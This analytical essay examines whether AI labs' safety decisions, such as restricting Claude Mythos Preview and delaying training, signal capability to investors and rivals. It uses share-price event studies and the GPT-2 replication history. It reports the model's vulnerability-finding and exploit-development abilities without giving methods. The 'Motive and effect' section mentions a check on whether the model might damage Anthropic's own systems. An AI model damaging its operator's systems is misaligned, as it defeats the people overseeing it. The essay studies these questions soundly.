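Most of the striking details in the coverage came from the published results. The 27-year-old flaw and the Firefox exploits would have been news even if Anthropic had put the model on sale that day. The general results were unrelated to the stated danger, but they also made the model look powerful. How powerful it looked depended on the test and the model it was compared with. On the mathematical olympiad, Mythos was 55 points ahead of Opus 4.6 but only about two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had scored 95.2%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder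 set of programming tasks, it led GPT-5.4 by 20 points.

The safety decision probably affected how seriously people took these results. Developers report better scores with almost every new model, and readers are used to ignoring such claims. Companies decline to sell their best model much less often, and this gave reporters a simple story in which the company withheld the model because of its scores.

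Withholding the model also kept most people from being disappointed by it. If Anthropic had released it generally, thousands of users would have published its failures within days. Because the release was restricted, the press had to rely largely on examples Anthropic had chosen. Schneier and Lie complained that the public had seen a "highlight reel" and could not tell how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable.

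Investors and reporters reacted strongly to the draft post that leaked in March, almost two weeks before Anthropic announced who would get the model. The timing is rough evidence that a claim of great capability could cause alarm without a formal decision to withhold the model. But the draft also contained a warning, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the reaction.

### The marketing charge

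Sam Altman made his "fear-based marketing" remark on journalist Ashlee Vance's Core Memory podcast, where he appeared with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* lists "the Mythos thing" among the episode's topics. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), Altman called the restriction on Claude Mythos "clearly incredible marketing" and compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb and announces, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million".

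The joke works because Anthropic was describing a danger while offering the remedy, and its partners included some of the world's largest software buyers. The figure is a little unfair if it refers to the usage credits, which Anthropic was giving away. But free credits are a common way to win customers, and Anthropic had already set the price for usage after they ran out.

Altman also accused some people in the industry of using safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group. This complaint is about who gets access to the technology, and it would still apply even if Anthropic's warning were entirely sincere.

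Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, which was preparing a restricted release of a similar model, and he has also issued many warnings. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The charge may still be true, and because Altman has both sold AI and warned about it, he may understand better than most people how warnings can help sell it.

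The charge is older than Mythos. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records critics who thought that people like Elon Musk talked about AI risk to win a technical race or increase sales. The survey replies that this "conspiracy" fails because Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the argument. The donation is decent evidence that his concern was real, but a sincere person's warnings can still help sell a product.

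Lee Vinsel, a historian and sociologist of technology at Virginia Tech, made a related argument that is more useful here because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Vinsel's essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) introduced the term "criti-hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, defines this as criticism that relies on hype about the technology it criticises and adds to that hype. One of its examples is US senator Jeff Merkley's worry that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. This worry assumes that emotion recognition works, and it draws attention away from the harms that the systems can do in hiring or criminal investigations, some of which happen because the systems work badly.

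Vinsel was mainly addressing critics who believe a company's sales pitch but see harm where the company promises benefits. With Mythos, the company supplied both the pitch and the criticism. Vice extended the idea to talk of AI catastrophe when it introduced a podcast with Vinsel as the guest, suggesting that people predict ruin "when they're selling something".

Criti-hype is similar to the signalling claim because in both, a warning can advertise the thing it warns about. But criti-hype requires exaggeration, while investors and rivals can learn even from an accurate warning that a model is strong. To show that the Mythos warning was criti-hype, a critic would have to show that Anthropic overstated the model's abilities.

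### Checking the claims

This is hard to show for the flaws that Anthropic named. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux could inspect the reports and issued patches. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. These are verifiable disclosures in Grossman and Milgrom's sense. The hashes are weaker evidence for now, because they prove that Anthropic had certain documents but not that the documents describe anything serious.

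Milgrom's sceptical buyer would still assume that the missing false-alarm rate was bad. A partial answer is that most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues describe involve errors in how a program uses memory, which automatic tools can confirm. They reported no false positives in FFmpeg for this reason. Schneier and Lie's objection is stronger for flaws that only a human expert can confirm.

The severity of the flaws is also in dispute. The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The security researcher Patrick Garrity later found that Mythos rated about 90% of its bugs as high severity, while the maintainers of the affected projects put the share closer to 60%. That gap suggests some exaggeration. Fewer than 1% of the flaws had been fixed as of September, but this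 is weak evidence about the model, since people have to check and repair each flaw by hand.

Independent tests support a more modest claim than the headlines made. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks and called the model a step up "in a landscape where cyber performance was already rapidly improving". Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* stressed the institute's finding that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

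Schneier and Lie also mention that Aisle, a security company, reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. This counts against the idea that only Mythos could have found those flaws, though flaws are easier to find once someone has published where they are.

The result also matters less than it seems to, because an attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do harm. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to see whether the model was overhyped, and concluded that it was a major advance in exploit development. So there is strong independent evidence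 for the ability that mattered most to Anthropic's decision. The famous 27-year-old bug was a rather poor example of that ability, because the achievement was mostly in finding it.

The revenue Anthropic gave up is probably the weakest reply its defenders can offer, because a company that cared only about publicity might have accepted the same loss. Anthropic did turn away customers who would have paid for its best model. But if it had never planned to sell this version widely, it gave up less than the headlines implied. The restriction on models of this class also lasted only about two months, while Anthropic built relationships with important customers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join.

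### Motive and effect

The tests and patches settle most of the argument about whether Mythos was a strong model, and they show that "pure hype" is wrong. But they don't explain why Anthropic presented the model as it did, because a company can use accurate claims as advertising.

Evidence about motive has to come from elsewhere, ideally from what the company did when no outsiders were watching. The system card reports that before staff began using an early version widely in February, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, its first such check. This could not have impressed customers at the time, which suggests that the concern was real, although we have only Anthropic's word that the check happened. Schneier and Lie thought the published evidence inadequate but still regarded the decision to hold the model back as "evidence of seriousness".

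Amodei has argued that warnings are not the main reason people dislike AI. In remarks that Willison (2026) quoted in August, he blamed a long decline of trust in companies and governments, and said some people had urged Anthropic to run a "glitzy marketing campaign" with a positive message. If so, at least some of those who wanted better publicity for Anthropic did not think frightening people would achieve it. But they may have been thinking of the general public, while Altman's joke was about corporate customers who might pay for protection.

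The claim that a warning signals capability does not depend on whether the developer was sincere, so the effect of the coverage is a separate question from sincerity. Answering it would require knowing whether people who read "too dangerous to release" thought the model was stronger than the published results justified, and whether any of them invested or sped up their own work as a result.

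## How investors price a safety decision

Investors lose money when they misread a cautious decision, so share prices should be a better guide to what they inferred than their comments to reporters. But share prices move every day, usually for several reasons at once, and Anthropic had no public share price until it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. For its earlier cautious decisions, the only share prices available are those of related companies, such as chipmakers, security firms and listed rivals. The delay of 30 November is a rare case in which the cautious developer's own shares were trading.

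### Event studies

Economists measure the reaction to a piece of news with an event study, a method that Eugene Fama and three colleagues made popular in 1969 by applying it to 940 stock splits. They estimate how far a share would have moved that day without the news, and subtract this from how far it did move. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = share's return − β × market's return

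A return is the percentage change in a share's price. β (beta) is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the whole market moves by 1%. Researchers typically estimate it from several months of past daily prices.

Suppose a company with a beta of 1.5 announces a delay, and its shares rise 7% on a day when the market rises 2%. The market accounts for 3 points of the rise, so the abnormal return is 4%. Whether that is unusual depends on how much the share price normally varies. If the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, a move at least this large happens on roughly one day in twenty, and the delay is a plausible cause. If the standard deviation is 6%, such a move happens on about half of all days, and the 4% could easily be noise.

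The method can't separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together. If the company also won a large contract that morning, the 4% is the sum of both effects, and the share price doesn't show how much each contributed. The delay might have added 1 point and the contract 3. Or the contract might have added 6 and the delay taken away 2, in which case investors disliked the delay even though the shares rose.

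Fama's team could largely ignore this problem because unrelated news tends to average out over 940 events. Someone studying a single delay has to separate its effect from that of the other news. If one piece of news came out before the other, they can compare prices at different hours. They can also look at the shares of other companies that only one of the two should affect.

### 30 November, hour by hour

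Amodei published his essay before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. New York time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay at 9:07. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full passage in which Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay.

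Besides the new date, investors had to consider Anthropic's changes to staffing and model development. Nolan reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It would also try a 14-day wait before using a new model to help develop the next one.

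The shares opened about 7% higher, but rumours about encryption had already been circulating for days. Over the weekend, Elon Musk had posted that a "few people" had told him an AI laboratory could break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*). On Sunday, Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, announced the formation of a Cryptography Incident Review Group.

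Reuters' *Anthropic plans announcement around ‘the security of post-quantum encryption’, sources say* (2026) followed with more definite news. Three unnamed people told the agency that Anthropic would soon announce something about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The story was out by 11:07, when Hindustan Times' *Anthropic prepares post-quantum encryption announcement amid cybersecurity concerns, sources say* (2026) appeared. Nolan's article, published at 10:33, mentions the rumours but not the coming announcement, so Reuters probably published its story after the opening rise.

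The shares kept climbing. At 3:48 p.m., Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) reported them up 11% at $102. They closed at $106.45, up $14.57 or 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Reports that gave the rise as 7%, 11% or nearly 16% were all correct, because reporters wrote them at different times of day.

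The discovery was less alarming than the rumours. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that evening that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. The attack only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two encryption standards, and Anthropic said it posed no real-world risk to today's security.

### How much of the rise came from the delay

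Anthropic's beta is impossible to estimate properly because its shares had traded on only six earlier days. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) described them sliding in their first week while shares in AI infrastructure surged, so a beta calculated from those days might even be negative. The best option is to try several plausible values. The table uses the Nasdaq Composite as the market and also includes the previous trading day, Friday 27 November.

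| | Nasdaq | Anthropic | Abnormal return, β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 27 November | +2.3% | +11.0% | 8.7% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Monday 30 November | +1.5% | +15.9% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 11.5% |

Monday's abnormal return is large whichever beta we use. But the shares had also beaten the market on Friday, before the public knew about the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) called Friday their best day since the listing. Investors may have been reacting to early encryption rumours, or buying back a share that had fallen too far. Either way, Anthropic's shares could rise about 11% in a day without a safety announcement.

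The Nasdaq may also be the wrong comparison, because AI shares in particular were recovering from a sell-off. Reuters reported that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, was up almost 9% on Monday afternoon and its competitor Nebius almost 8%. Measured against companies like these, only about half of Anthropic's rise was abnormal. Alphabet rose 7.4%, but it is both a rival of Anthropic and one of its early investors, so its gain fits almost any explanation.

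The intraday prices are more informative. The shares opened about 7% higher and gained roughly another 8% by the close, probably after the Reuters story. Investors usually absorb public news about a large company within minutes, so the delay is unlikely to account for much more than the opening 7%. Even that is a generous estimate, because the opening price was the first regular-session price since Friday and also reflected a weekend of rumours.

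Security companies' shares offer another check, because a weakness in encryption might bring those companies a lot of new business, while a six-week delay at Anthropic is hardly a reason to buy them. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a report for the Korean site iNews24, gives Monday's gains as 11.9% for Cloudflare, 10.1% for Palo Alto Networks, 8.8% for Zscaler and 8.3% for CrowdStrike. *Stocks Close Out Volatile November With a Win* (Venema, 2026) lists Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks alongside Anthropic among the day's biggest gainers. Encryption news evidently moved prices a lot that day, although this doesn't show how much of Anthropic's own rise it caused.

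The later price rises slightly favour the other side. If investors had bought Anthropic only because they thought it had broken encryption, the price should have slipped once they learned the attack was theoretical. Instead it rose by another 5% over the next two days, to $111.78, and then by 7.1% on Thursday 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). But Anthropic had other good news that week. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reported that an analyst at the investment bank Baird had begun covering the company with a buy recommendation and thought sentiment about AI was "too bearish". The day before Thursday's rise, eight technology companies, including Anthropic, had also called for faster adoption of post-quantum encryption.

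### What the explanations leave out

정 reported a view in the market that the safety measures had increased trust in Anthropic, and said some investors were probably buying cheaply after the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (2026) attributed the rise mostly to the encryption rumours, and suggested that publicity alone was enough to revive the shares. *AI竞速"踩刹车"！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, described the delay and the encryption reports as developing together and did not choose between them as explanations. None of the three proposed that investors had taken the delay as a sign of a powerful model.

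A developer's share price may rise after a safety decision because investors trust the developer more, even if they don't think its models are more capable. An accident like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face can drive away a developer's customers and bring new rules, so shareholders may welcome a delay that makes an accident less likely, even when the developer's model is mediocre. Investors would then have moved money, as premise 3 requires, without making the inference in premise 2. A rise in the share price after a safety decision is therefore not enough to show that investors treated caution as a sign of capability.

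If the encryption news was the main cause, investors were probably rewarding capability, since an unreleased Claude model had made the discovery. But the evidence of that capability was a research result, which Anthropic could have published without delaying anything. The two pieces of news may also have reinforced each other. Investors who had heard all weekend that Anthropic could break encryption might have taken Monday's delay as confirmation, despite Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted it. In that case the delay had no separate effect to measure, because investors interpreted it in light of the rumours.

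Much of the surprise on 30 November came from the shares not falling, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks and changed nothing else, the company would be worth 1.1% less at a discount rate of 10% a year. On Friday's market value of about $1.23 trillion, that is a loss of roughly $13 billion, which would be too small to notice in a share that had moved 11% the session before.

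The larger risk for shareholders is that rivals win customers during the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors would have worried less about this if they thought Anthropic was well ahead, and they already had some reason to think so. A few weeks earlier METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Because investors already had evidence like this, they had less to learn about capability from the delay.

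The delay may have raised the share price by a few per cent, had no effect, or lowered it a little while other news pushed it up. The 7% rise at the open is a reasonable upper limit for the delay's contribution.

### Mythos and the security companies

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, its shares were not yet trading, but security companies' shares were. They had already fallen on 27 March, after the draft post about the model's hacking abilities leaked, and they fell again on 9 April, two days after the official announcement. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* gives the closing falls as 11.4% for Zscaler, 8.6% for Cloudflare, 7.5% for CrowdStrike, 5.4% for SentinelOne and 3.9% for Palo Alto Networks. The wider market rose that day, so the abnormal falls were even larger for companies with a positive beta.

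The usual explanation is that investors were reacting to capability and feared AI models would do the work these companies sell. The restriction should have helped security companies, because it kept the model away from most attackers and gave CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, access to it. The shares might well have fallen further if Anthropic had put Mythos on general sale.

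Even the link to capability is open to doubt. Investors should have priced in Tuesday's news well before Thursday's close. Snowflake and ServiceNow, which mainly sell other kinds of software, fell 11.8% and 7.9%, so investors seem to have been selling software companies in general. CRN also mentions that analysts gave mixed assessments of whether AI would help or hurt Zscaler. The press reports that CRN summarises may be right to blame Mythos, but a careful event study would treat the fall as only loosely tied to the announcement.

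By December, investors were responding to similar news in the opposite way. On 3 December, with AI's discoveries in cryptography still in the headlines, Zscaler rose 14.2%, CrowdStrike 13.6%, Cloudflare 13.3% and Fortinet 11.4%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks dominate December 3 session gainers, led by Zscaler's 14.2% surge* (2026). Investors seem to have seen a model that was good at hacking as a competitor to security companies in the spring, and as a reason for customers to buy more protection in December. Both views are reasonable, so it is hard to predict from a capability signal alone which companies' shares will rise.

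### A slowdown for the whole industry

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in the first of his two essays on pacing. Altman and other AI leaders quickly supported him. On Monday Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). A fund that tracks the Nasdaq lost only 0.5%. If Nvidia's beta were 2, the market would account for 1 point of its fall and the remaining 2.3 points would be abnormal.

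Shares in some of the companies that buy the chips rose that morning, with Alphabet up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*).

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt companies selling data-centre equipment far more than companies buying it. If AI stopped improving so quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building and "digest what they have". Their spending would fall while revenue kept coming in, as happened when Amazon stopped adding warehouses after the pandemic. Another analyst, Dan Ives, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up.

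Luria named Amazon as one of the companies that would benefit from spending less, but its shares fell about 1.6%. This fits Ives's account slightly better, because under his account companies with competitive models of their own would benefit more than buyers of chips in general. But one company's share price on one morning isn't enough to decide between the accounts.

Oil had risen above $108 a barrel that day, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. All three can push share prices down, but they don't readily explain why chipmakers fell while Alphabet and Meta rose. That split is therefore better evidence about the slowdown than the size of any single fall.

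Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 13%. SoftBank owns much else, but its share price may have been the closest public measure of OpenAI's value that day. The fall suggests that investors thought a general slowdown would be bad for a leading developer, even one whose chief executive was calling for it.

That makes sense if the news was mostly about the industry. When several leaders ask everyone to slow down, investors learn much more about how soon any company might be able to sell a better model than about which company has the best one. Luria doubted that investors had learned much about either, because the laboratories had not announced a halt to training, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down."

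### Imposed delays and private investors

In June, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the intervention "hugely bearish" for investors. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, he added that it caused "re-rating pressure", meaning that investors might value AI developers less if the government could delay their best products. The same article reported that a government directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

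Kedrosky's reaction shows why investors may dislike these delays, even though a government request is fairly credible evidence that a model is powerful. A powerful model is worth less to shareholders if its maker can't decide when to sell it, and a government that has stepped in once may do so again. By contrast, a developer that delays its own model can end the delay when it becomes too expensive.

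Other investors objected to the manner of the intervention more than to the idea of rules. Mark Pincus, who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation, but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". This suggests that a predictable delay, tied to a published test that a model had to pass, would lower valuations less than a sudden one. Neither Pincus nor Kedrosky offered any figures, and Anthropic's listing was still five months away, so these opinions were never tested against share prices.

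Some of Anthropic's private investors wanted Amodei to tone down his talk of AI catastrophe, according to a report by The Information that Axios cited in August. They had money at stake and probably knew more about the company than the public did. If they had believed that frightening statements made Anthropic more valuable, they would have had reason to encourage them. Their complaint counts against the view that voluntary warnings obviously work as marketing.

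The investors' objection is only modest evidence, because it reached Axios second-hand and their reasons are unclear. They may have worried about regulation, or about customers who don't want to buy something its own maker calls dangerous. They were also objecting to general warnings, and an investor can dislike those and still be impressed when the company withholds a particular model. Another Anthropic investor told Axios that the company's warnings were credible, and that it was unclear who else in the industry would be willing or able to speak so candidly.

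Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", for its mission. If so, the price early investors eventually got can't show whether they did well because of those choices or in spite of them.

### Testing the pattern

Taken at face value, these cases suggest that investors distinguish between kinds of delay. They bid up the shares of a company that delayed its own model, sold shares in the industry's suppliers when its leaders wanted everyone to slow down, and complained when a government imposed a delay. This is roughly what one would expect, since a voluntary delay by one company is mostly news about that company, including how comfortable its managers feel with their lead. A general slowdown is news about demand for computing power, and an imposed delay is news about who controls the product.

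The rise in chipmakers' shares on 30 November doesn't fit this account well. Amodei's second essay repeated his September call for the industry to slow down and added proposals for legislation. At almost the same time, according to 金融界, Altman and Brockman published a proposal for common limits on superintelligent AI. If talk of a general slowdown had lowered chip shares in September, it should have lowered them again. But the Philadelphia index of chip companies rose 2.7%, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) lists gains of 3.1% for Intel, 1.4% for Nvidia and 0.8% for AMD.

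Several explanations could still save the account. Prices respond to surprises, and by November investors had known Amodei's views for eleven weeks. They may also have come to share Luria's doubt that the industry would slow down, or the rebound in AI shares may have hidden a small negative effect. Oil and interest rates may also have done more of the damage in September than the headlines implied. Each is plausible, but an account that needs one of them has not been confirmed.

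The evidence is thinner still for the part of the pattern that matters most to the signalling claim. It comes from a single voluntary delay by a company that had been listed for eleven days, on a day when separate news about its capabilities could also have moved its share price. OpenAI's pauses in August and September would have been useful comparisons, but OpenAI had no share price.

A better test of whether investors reward caution may come soon. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. By the middle of that month the shares will have traded for about 40 days, enough for a rough estimate of beta and of how much the price moves on an ordinary day. If Anthropic announced an extension in a week without rumours about encryption, a clear rise in the share price would be much better evidence than the trading on 30 November,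 though it could reflect trust in the company as easily as belief in the model. A fall would suggest that investors had begun to wonder whether the company was unwilling to train its next model or unable to make it safe.

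## How rivals respond to a withheld model

Premise 4, that the response to caution speeds up development, depends mostly on rival developers, because they can change how fast they work, while investors can only move money. Rivals should also be better than investors at judging what a withheld model means, because they build similar models. But their decisions are much harder to observe than share prices. A company rarely announces that it has brought forward a training run, let alone that it did so because of a competitor's warning.

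### What a rival can learn

A rival can learn from a withheld model that the capability is possible, roughly how the developer reached it, and that someone else is ahead.

Knowing that something is possible matters because research often fails, and laboratories avoid projects that seem unlikely to succeed. Suppose a laboratory thinks a $10 million project has a 30% chance of producing something worth $25 million. The expected return is $7.5 million, less than the cost, so the laboratory doesn't try it. Then a competitor announces a model that can do what the project was meant to achieve. The laboratory raises its estimate to 80%, which brings the expected return to $20 million.

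A rival that learns it is behind may hurry or give up, depending on how much is left to win. If the competitor signs up most of the customers before the laboratory catches up, success may be worth only $12 million. An 80% chance of that is worth $9.6 million, which is less than the attempt costs.

A rival can learn more or less about the method depending on what the developer publishes. A research paper can contain most of what a competent team needs to reproduce it. An announcement without a paper contains much less, but rivals can at least learn from the stated danger which capability to pursue, and a price list gives them a clue to the model's size. Anthropic also described how it had used Mythos to search for software flaws, so competitors could try the same search with models they already had.

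Rivals would learn all of this from an ordinary release too, so only the extra effect of withholding counts against caution.

### GPT-2

The best-documented case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and reconstructs what happened inside OpenAI and among the people who tried to copy the model.

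GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 345 million for BERT, a Google model from the year before. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a plausible news story that quoted an invented Bolivian biologist. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, so it kept back the larger versions and the training data. It published a paper, part of the code, and the smallest version, which had 117 million parameters. In May it described this as a staged release. It had released a version with 774 million parameters by August, and it released the largest in November.

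OpenAI's staff were not sure that GPT-2 was dangerous. A senior member of the company, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said the decision to withhold it was partly symbolic, because researchers would need practice at withholding models before doing so really mattered. Google also influenced the timing. In January, its researchers had published a post about a related design, Transformer-XL, that listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and others concluded that Google would soon have a similar model and would not warn anyone about it, so they wanted to shape the discussion first.

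At least five groups built comparable models within eight months of the announcement.

| 2019 | Who | What they built | What they made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover, a similar model specialised in fake news | Training code and smaller versions; the largest in September |
| June | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany | An attempt at the 1.5-billion version, much weaker than the original | Not the model |
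| August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University | A 1.5-billion version, slightly worse than OpenAI's largest but better than its second-largest | The whole model |
| August | NVIDIA, the chipmaker | Megatron, with 8.3 billion parameters | Code, but not the model |
| September | Salesforce, a software company | CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters and more control over style and content | The whole model |

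Much of the computing power came from Google, whose TensorFlow Research Cloud programme gave researchers free use of TPUs, the company's own AI chips. Leahy had nearly given up when the programme's staff asked about his work. He said he needed a much larger machine, and they gave him one. He valued the computing he used at about $43,000. Gokaslan and Cohen used about $500,000 worth, though Gokaslan said they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could train such a model for under $10,000. The Grover and CTRL teams also thanked Google for help with computing.

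Google had a commercial reason for this generosity. Researchers have to adapt the code for a large model to a particular kind of chip, so anyone building on a GPT-2 copy made for TPUs would find it easiest to keep renting TPUs. NVIDIA similarly published Megatron's code because it wanted people to train large models on its chips. Google also wanted to avoid blame. According to Gokaslan, the programme's staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention.

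### Who held back

OpenAI had little success persuading people directly. Leahy announced in June that he would publish his model unless someone changed his mind, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, and two researchers who had co-written the GPT-2 paper. Clark described how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy found him sympathetic and became somewhat more worried, but still leaned towards publishing.

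A researcher named Buck at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then changed Leahy's mind with a different argument. Buck thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that if researchers mocked and undercut the first laboratory to take its time over a release, later laboratories with more dangerous models would feel pressure to rush. Leahy immediately agreed and kept his model private.

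Several companies followed OpenAI in withholding models, though they did not agree with it. Hugging Face, which had trained its own version of OpenAI's model, said it would not release a larger one until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger but followed its release schedule out of respect. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model and did not publish it. In early 2020, Google withheld a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot and Microsoft withheld a 17-billion-parameter language model.

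Cameron believed that NVIDIA and Microsoft withheld models because of OpenAI's warning. This may well be right, but Cameron had an interest in believing it, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers behind the large companies' withheld models. A company may also keep a model private because it is valuable.

NVIDIA and Microsoft copied OpenAI's caution about releasing models but kept building larger ones. NVIDIA's model was more than five times the size of GPT-2, and Microsoft's was eleven times its size. Withholding a model helps a good deal if the danger is what strangers might do with a downloaded copy, but it does much less to slow a race between developers, who can learn from models they never publish.

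### Withholding or publishing?

OpenAI withheld its largest version for almost nine months, but Gokaslan and Cohen put a similar one online after a little over six. By that count, replication shortened the delay by about two and a half months. Shevlane estimates that it took four to seven months before someone with bad intentions could have downloaded a comparable model. By either estimate, replication shortened the delay but did not eliminate it. The full effect may have been somewhat larger, because Cameron acknowledged that the spread of similar models contributed to OpenAI's decision to release in November, and OpenAI might otherwise have waited longer.

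Withholding GPT-2 could not have caused reversal on this measure, because the alternative was to publish it on 14 February, and nobody could have downloaded a copy before then. The same is true of any finished model that a developer could have released at once. For such a model, caution can cause reversal only by making other, more powerful models arrive sooner.

Withholding GPT-2 gave some people a reason to rebuild a model they could otherwise have downloaded. Leahy said that OpenAI had turned the model into "something magical, something scary", which made copying it seem much cooler. He thought the same mystique would put off established researchers. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, wanted defenders to be able to study a strong text generator, and thought the biggest danger was not releasing one. Gokaslan and Cohen set out to show that withholding was futile, under the title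 *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*.

Rivals could reproduce GPT-2 so quickly only because OpenAI had published the method. GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of models whose design everyone in the field already knew, and OpenAI had taken its training text from the public internet. Leahy had never used that kind of model before, and he estimated that the published code was about 80% of what he needed. A New York University professor predicted that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two, and the Grover team took less than two months.

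OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 explains much of why others wanted to copy it, but they could do so quickly mostly because of the paper and code. The larger models that followed are harder to attribute to OpenAI's caution. NVIDIA wanted to sell chips, and would have had the same motive if OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full. Anyone who took GPT-2 as evidence that bigger models worked better could have learned that from the published test results.

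The effect on Leahy outlasted the delay in GPT-2's release. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, only through its own service. The mystique around GPT-2 may have contributed to this effort, although by then OpenAI also had commercial reasons for keeping its models closed.

GPT-2 is an imperfect guide to how rivals would respond today. In 2019 a student with free computing time could copy one of the world's best language models. Now only a few companies can afford to train one, and they no longer publish their methods in such detail. Fewer rivals can respond, and they have less to copy, but each can spend far more if it decides to hurry.

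### OpenAI after Mythos

Seven years later, OpenAI was the rival. On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI widened a programme that gives security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. Expert Insights' headline, *OpenAI Fires Back at Anthropic With A New Agent*, presented this as retaliation.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Those who verified their identity most thoroughly would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security-related requests and that could help them analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI did not mention Anthropic, but its statement that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend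 themselves" is easy to read as a criticism of Anthropic's decision to hand-pick its partners.

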